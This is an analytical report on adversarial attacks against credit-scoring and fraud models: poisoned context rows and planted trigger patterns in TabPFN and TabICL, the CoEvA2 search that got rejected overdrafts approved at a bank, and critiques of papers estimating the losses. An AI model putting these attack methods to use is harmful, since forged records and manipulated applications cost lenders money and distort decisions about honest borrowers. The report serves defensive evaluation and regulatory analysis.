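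For a bank, the important difference is timing. If the model reads a table that staff update during the day, a forged row affects the next decision, and the forger can delete it afterwards. An ordinary applicant cannot enter a loan with a false outcome, so the threat comes from employees or intruders with write access. Overall accuracy would not reveal the attack, since the other predictions hardly changed. Alparslan recommends restricting write access, logging the context behind each decision, and checking for duplicates of the new row. That check found every forged copy and raised a false alarm on about 2% of ordinary rows, but it would miss a row that was merely similar.

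Nassiri and colleagues planted a reusable pattern in the context. When 10 of the 2,000 context rows carried the pattern, TabPFN-2.5 classified as harmless 96% of the malicious network records that also carried it, and TabICL did so for more than 99%. Accuracy did not fall systematically when they only chose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, favouring those nearest the other class.

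### Are lenders using these models?

Financial firms are interested, but public evidence does not show TabPFN or TabICL making live loan or fraud decisions. Prior Labs (2026) announced in March that Creditplus Bank, a German consumer lender, would work with it on using TabPFN to approve car loans and leases. In April, Prior Labs (2026) described a project with the Canadian bank TD as an exploration of forecasting. Taktile, which sells decision software, offers TabPFN to risk, fraud and compliance teams and calls it valuable for fraud checks, but that statement does not show that TabPFN decides live cases. SAP (2026), which owns Prior Labs, made TabPFN-3.5 available to its business customers in September.

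Related models are already in use. NVIDIA's *NeoSpace Develops Large Tabular Foundation Models for Financial Institutions* describes one that a Latin American institution uses in marketing, to find customers likely to take out instalment credit, not to approve applications. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* reports that the payment company Adyen has deployed pretrained models built for transaction data, a different type from those attacked here. Even research on accuracy is recent, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* noted in May 2026 that until then the models had not been systematically evaluated for credit risk.

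The attack results therefore concern a possible deployment, and which of them apply will depend on its form. Creditplus is to receive distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. If these do not read past loans when scoring an application, a forged context row could not immediately change a decision, and a hardened context would protect them only if distillation preserved its effect. Their resistance to altered applications would need a separate test.

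## Evidence from working lenders, and estimates of losses

Most of the attacks on credit models described so far ran on public loan records, against models that no lender used. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, attacked a model in use at BGL BNP Paribas, the Luxembourg bank whose records Simonetto later used. They found valid ways to get 8.45% of correctly rejected overdraft requests approved. After retraining the model, they found none with the same attack.

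### An overdraft model at a bank

The bank's model decides whether to allow payments that would overdraw a customer's account. It is a random forest of 500 trees that uses 46 features from about a dozen sources, and it had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Its accuracy was 99% on training data but 80% on test data, so it had overfitted the training data.

The model approves requests automatically but sends rejections to an employee, who can overrule them. The employee therefore never sees a manipulated request that the model approves. If the model rejects one, the employee may spot the manipulation or may approve the request anyway. The bank later checks whether the customer repaid, but by then the money has gone, and an unpaid overdraft looks much the same whether it came from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

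The attacker could change 16 of the 46 features. Ghamizi and colleagues could not name them because of a confidentiality agreement, so they give invented examples of similar complexity. A customer's debt rate, for instance, must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The bank sets each customer's risk grade, so the attacker cannot change it. Readers cannot judge how easily a customer could alter the real 16.

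Standard attacks produced nothing usable, because none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. An attack designed for decision trees did fool the model on 75% of the requests, and two gradient attacks, run on a neural network that imitated the forest, had success rates of 17% and 80%.

Ghamizi and colleagues therefore built CoEvA2, a genetic algorithm and the forerunner of MOEVA. Unlike MOEVA, CoEvA2 adds its goals into one score, where lower is better:

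score = 2p + d + 100/a + 1,000v.

Here p is the model's probability for the "reject" class, d is the L2 distance from the original request, a is the overdraft amount and v is the average constraint violation. The weights make validity the first priority. Reducing v by 0.01 improves the score by 10, while reducing p from 0.6 to 0.3 improves it by only 0.6.

The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. The table gives the share of requests for which each method met each goal. The last column counts only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units, the level the researchers treated as relevant.

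| Method | Valid | Fooled the model | Both | Both, above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for validity only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree attack adapted to the constraints | 0.20% | 25.85% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| CoEvA2 without the distance goal | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 without the amount goal | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

Keeping close to the original request helped the attacker because the original already satisfied every rule. Without the distance goal, the search moved too far from the original to find another valid record.

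The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but they came from only about 340 requests. That is nearly 40 per request, and CoEvA2 keeps 40 candidates at a time, so most of the examples are probably variants of the same few solutions. The 8.45% figure is therefore the better measure of exposure.

In the successful attacks, the overdraft reached the system's maximum within about 200 generations. Requiring an employee to review every overdraft above a set amount could limit this damage without changing the model, because an attacker would have to stay below that amount to avoid review.

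The search also needed far more access than a customer has. It used the model's probability for every candidate and ran for 10,000 generations, which took almost nine minutes per request on the bank's server. The result is therefore closer to what an insider could do.

### What retraining showed

To defend the forest, Ghamizi and colleagues labelled 4,000 successful adversarial examples as requests to reject, added them to the training data and retrained the model. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new requests and found no valid adversarial examples. If those requests are representative, this search would probably succeed on fewer than one in 1,000 of the bank's rejected requests.

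The paper calls the retrained system immune to the attack, but the evidence supports this only for the search and settings tested. The researchers did not try a longer search or a different one. They also did not report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost through retraining. In Simonetto's later tests on the bank's records, adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy for only two of five neural networks.

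The researchers proposed running the two forests side by side. If the original approves a request that the retrained one rejects, they consider the request likely to be an attack. Whether it is depends on how often the forests disagree about honest customers, which the paper does not report. Suppose the retrained forest rejects 1% of 100,000 honest requests that the original approves, and ten attacks also get past the original. Even if the retrained forest catches all ten, only about 1% of the 1,010 flagged requests are attacks. The comparison could still be useful for choosing which approvals an employee should check, since employees currently check none.

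### Real manipulation of applications and payments

Some borrowers misstate facts to get loans. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005* (Mian and Sufi, 2017) compared growth in the incomes stated on US mortgage applications with growth in the incomes reported to the tax authority in the same zip codes. Stated incomes outgrew tax-reported incomes most in poorer areas with low credit scores, and those areas later had high default rates. Zip-code averages cannot show who lied or whether a broker supplied the false figure.

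Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found behaviour closer to gaming a rule. Significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, and the difference exceeded 40 points for unverified assets. An applicant who reports $98,000 as $100,000 may be guessing that the lender has a threshold there, which requires no knowledge of the model or search for its errors.

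Official statistics show a large amount of payment fraud but give little information about how it gets past models. In their *2024 Report on Payment Fraud*, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area at €4.3 billion in 2022. They classify fraud by how the criminal got control of the payment, such as by stealing a card or tricking the customer into sending money. They therefore count a payment made with stolen card details the same way whether or not the thief adjusted it to lower its fraud score.

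There appears to be no confirmed public case of a real applicant or fraudster computing changes to a record to exploit an error in a credit or fraud model. All the attacks in the studies covered here were simulated. Ghamizi and colleagues mention that a check of the bank's historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year", but they do not say what those results were. Fraudsters in Ant International's payment records did react to declined payments by switching cards or trying smaller amounts. Such trial and error may exploit a model's weaknesses even if the fraudster knows nothing about the model.

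The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a lender would normally record a successful one as a default or an ordinary fraud and has little reason to publish it. But most criminals may not need anything more sophisticated than false statements and stolen identities, which are cheap and require no access to a model.

Checking documents works against only some of these methods. A payslip can expose a false income, and an identity check can expose a stolen name. Neither helps when an applicant asks for 9,000 dollars instead of 10,000 to get a better score, because that application contains no false statement. Identity checks can also be defeated, and Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI lists deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as one way to do it.

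### A 5% rise in expected loss

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, a paper from December 2025, estimates the financial damage from an attack on a small neural network, using an unnamed credit dataset. The PGD attack could change each rescaled column by up to 0.05, or a twentieth of a standard deviation if the paper used the standard scaling it mentions. The attack lowered ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 notional units.

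Expected loss is a standard measure in banking. For each loan it is

EL = PD × LGD × EAD,

where PD is the probability of default, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt that the lender would fail to recover, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed at that point. The portfolio's expected loss is the sum over all loans.

The paper does not specify how it obtained PD. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), a companion paper the same author published five days later, uses the model's own prediction. If the first paper did the same, as seems likely, its 5% is a change in the model's estimate rather than money lost.

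Suppose a lender has 100 loans of $10,000 each and recovers half of any loan that defaults. The model predicts a 15% chance of default for each of the 80 borrowers who will repay and a 40% chance for each of the 20 who won't. An attack then moves every prediction two percentage points in the wrong direction.

| Who alters their record | Expected loss, from the model | Actual loss on these 100 loans |
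|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Everybody | $106,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the borrowers who will default | $98,000 | $100,000 |

Expected loss rises by 6% when everybody's record changes, because the model rates 80 reliable borrowers as riskier, although the same 20 people default. It falls when only those 20 alter their records. A real attack could therefore lower this measure while costing the lender money on loans it should have refused.

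The first paper describes its attack as untargeted, meaning that it raises or lowers each prediction, whichever makes it more wrong. This would explain why expected loss rose. The paper also reports that, under attack, the highest predicted default probabilities exceeded the actual default rates, which is further evidence that the attack inflated the loss estimate.

An estimate of money lost would have to start from the lender's decisions. If y is 1 for a loan that defaults and 0 for one that is repaid, the loss is

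the sum, over approved loans only, of y × LGD × EAD.

The tester would compute this before and after an attack by risky applicants alone, and add the profit lost on good customers the model rejected. The paper says that the attack caused more missed defaults but gives no figures for them.

Its confidence intervals for expected loss with and without the attack do not overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the intervals do not show whether the calculated expected loss reflects the lender's real losses.

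The paper's formula for the best refusal threshold is also the wrong way round. A lender should refuse an applicant when the expected cost of a default exceeds the expected cost of losing a good customer, which happens when

PD > cost of losing a good customer ÷ (cost of losing a good customer + cost of a default).

If a default costs five times as much as losing a good customer, the threshold should be 1/6, or about 17%. The published formula gives 83% because it puts the cost of a default in the numerator. The paper says it finds thresholds by comparing costs directly, so the error may not have affected its results.

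The defence achieved less than the abstract suggests. Adversarial training raised ROC AUC under PGD from about 0.658 to 0.666, recovering only about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack. The paper also reports lower expected loss under attack with the defence, but a lower figure on this measure does not necessarily mean a safer portfolio.

### Are models more fragile under economic stress?

In the companion paper, Baviskar argues that attacks do more damage during economic stress. If so, a test in good times would overstate how safe a model is in a crisis. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into two groups using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move. Loans issued when the index was below 15 counted as calm, and those issued when it was above 20 counted as stressed. Baviskar trained a separate LightGBM model for each group and attacked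 2,000 test loans from each, with a budget of 0.1 per column.

| Measure | Calm, no attack | Calm, attack | Stress, no attack | Stress, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.0000 | 0.9554 | 1.0000 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy | 99.85% | 59.40% | 99.70% | 61.55% |
| Expected loss per loan | $157.12 | $491.03 | $161.80 | $481.85 |

ROC AUC fell by 0.045 in the calm group and 0.088 in the stressed one. The paper's main claim, that stress nearly doubles the damage, is based on the ratio of these two falls, 1.97. But the other two measures in the table, accuracy and expected loss, worsened more in the calm group. Expected loss rose by 212.5% there, compared with 197.8% in the stressed group. According to the abstract, however, economic loss also worsened substantially more under stress.

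The model's ROC AUC of 1.0000 without an attack is a much bigger problem. The Lending Club models in TabularBench score about 0.72, so this model almost certainly relied on a leaked column, such as money recovered after a default. Baviskar attributes the score to "high separability" of the features and treats it as a clean baseline. If such a column is present, the attack partly changes facts that do not exist when someone applies, so the results provide almost no evidence about applicants.

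The accuracy figures also show that the attack altered reliable borrowers' records. In the calm group, 17.4% of borrowers defaulted. If the attack had only hidden defaulters, even hiding all of them would have made the model wrong about just 17.4% of loans, but it was wrong about 40.6%. At least 23% of all loans must therefore belong to reliable borrowers whom the model now labels as defaulters. The tripling of expected loss again comes mostly from a rise in the estimated risk of reliable borrowers.

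The paper's figures for missed defaults do not fit its definitions. It reports that a threshold that flags the riskiest 10% of loans misses 2.9% of defaults in the calm group before any attack. But 2,000 loans with a default rate of 17.4% include 348 defaults, so a model that flags 200 loans must miss at least 148 defaults, or 43%. The finding that missed defaults rose almost three times as much under stress comes from a different threshold in the same table. At the 10% threshold, they rose slightly more in the calm group.

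Even with clean data, the design could not isolate the effect of economic stress. The calm group had about 166,000 loans and the stressed group about 101,000, so the two models differed in the amount of training data as well as in when the loans began. The United States was not in recession in either year, and the default rates differed by less than one percentage point. A better test would attack the same model on loans from both periods, repeat the training with several random seeds, and include a real downturn.

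Both papers also suggest that SHAP values shift before predictions get worse, so changes in a model's explanations give early warning of an attack. The companion paper bases this on a 24.4% drop in explanation stability and an 8.8% drop in ROC AUC. The first figure compares the stressed group with the calm one, while the second compares attacked loans with unaltered ones, so together they cannot show whether explanations change before predictions do.

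### What supervisors require

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the high-risk duties apply to a consumer loan model but not to a typical card-fraud model.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires providers to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the solutions should suit the system's risks and context. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the summary mentions no such requirement for robustness.

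The article refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether this covers customers who adjust their own applications, since the lender invited them to apply. The article does not prescribe a particular attack, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026, but a package that included an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

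The amending law cites delays to technical standards as one reason for the changes. Such standards could eventually specify a test. Under the Act, a system that meets the official standard for a requirement is presumed to comply with that requirement. The two European bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the others still in development.

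Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 legal analysis by Nolte, found shortcomings in the provisions and aimed to inform that work. The results on Lending Club loans suggest that much will depend on the details of the tests. If a standard called for a gradient attack and discarded invalid records, a model could pass even though a search limited to valid records defeats it almost completely.

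US guidance is less specific. In April 2026, three banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Both of Baviskar's papers cite the 2011 guidance as a reason for their tests. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models and AI, but not generative or agentic systems, so it applies to credit and fraud models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

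The guidance recommends testing models on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring performance over time. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A reviewer could use an adversarial test as part of this review, but the guidance does not call for one or set a passing score.

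The guidance is also not binding. It says regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

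A bank can compare predictions with outcomes to detect that its model has started to miss more defaults or frauds, whatever the cause, but the comparison does not show whether someone is exploiting the model. It is also slow for loans, because a borrower may take months or years to default. It is least informative about applicants the model refused, since the bank usually never learns whether they would have repaid. BGL BNP Paribas partly filled that gap by using customers' later transactions to judge whether they would have repaid a rejected overdraft.
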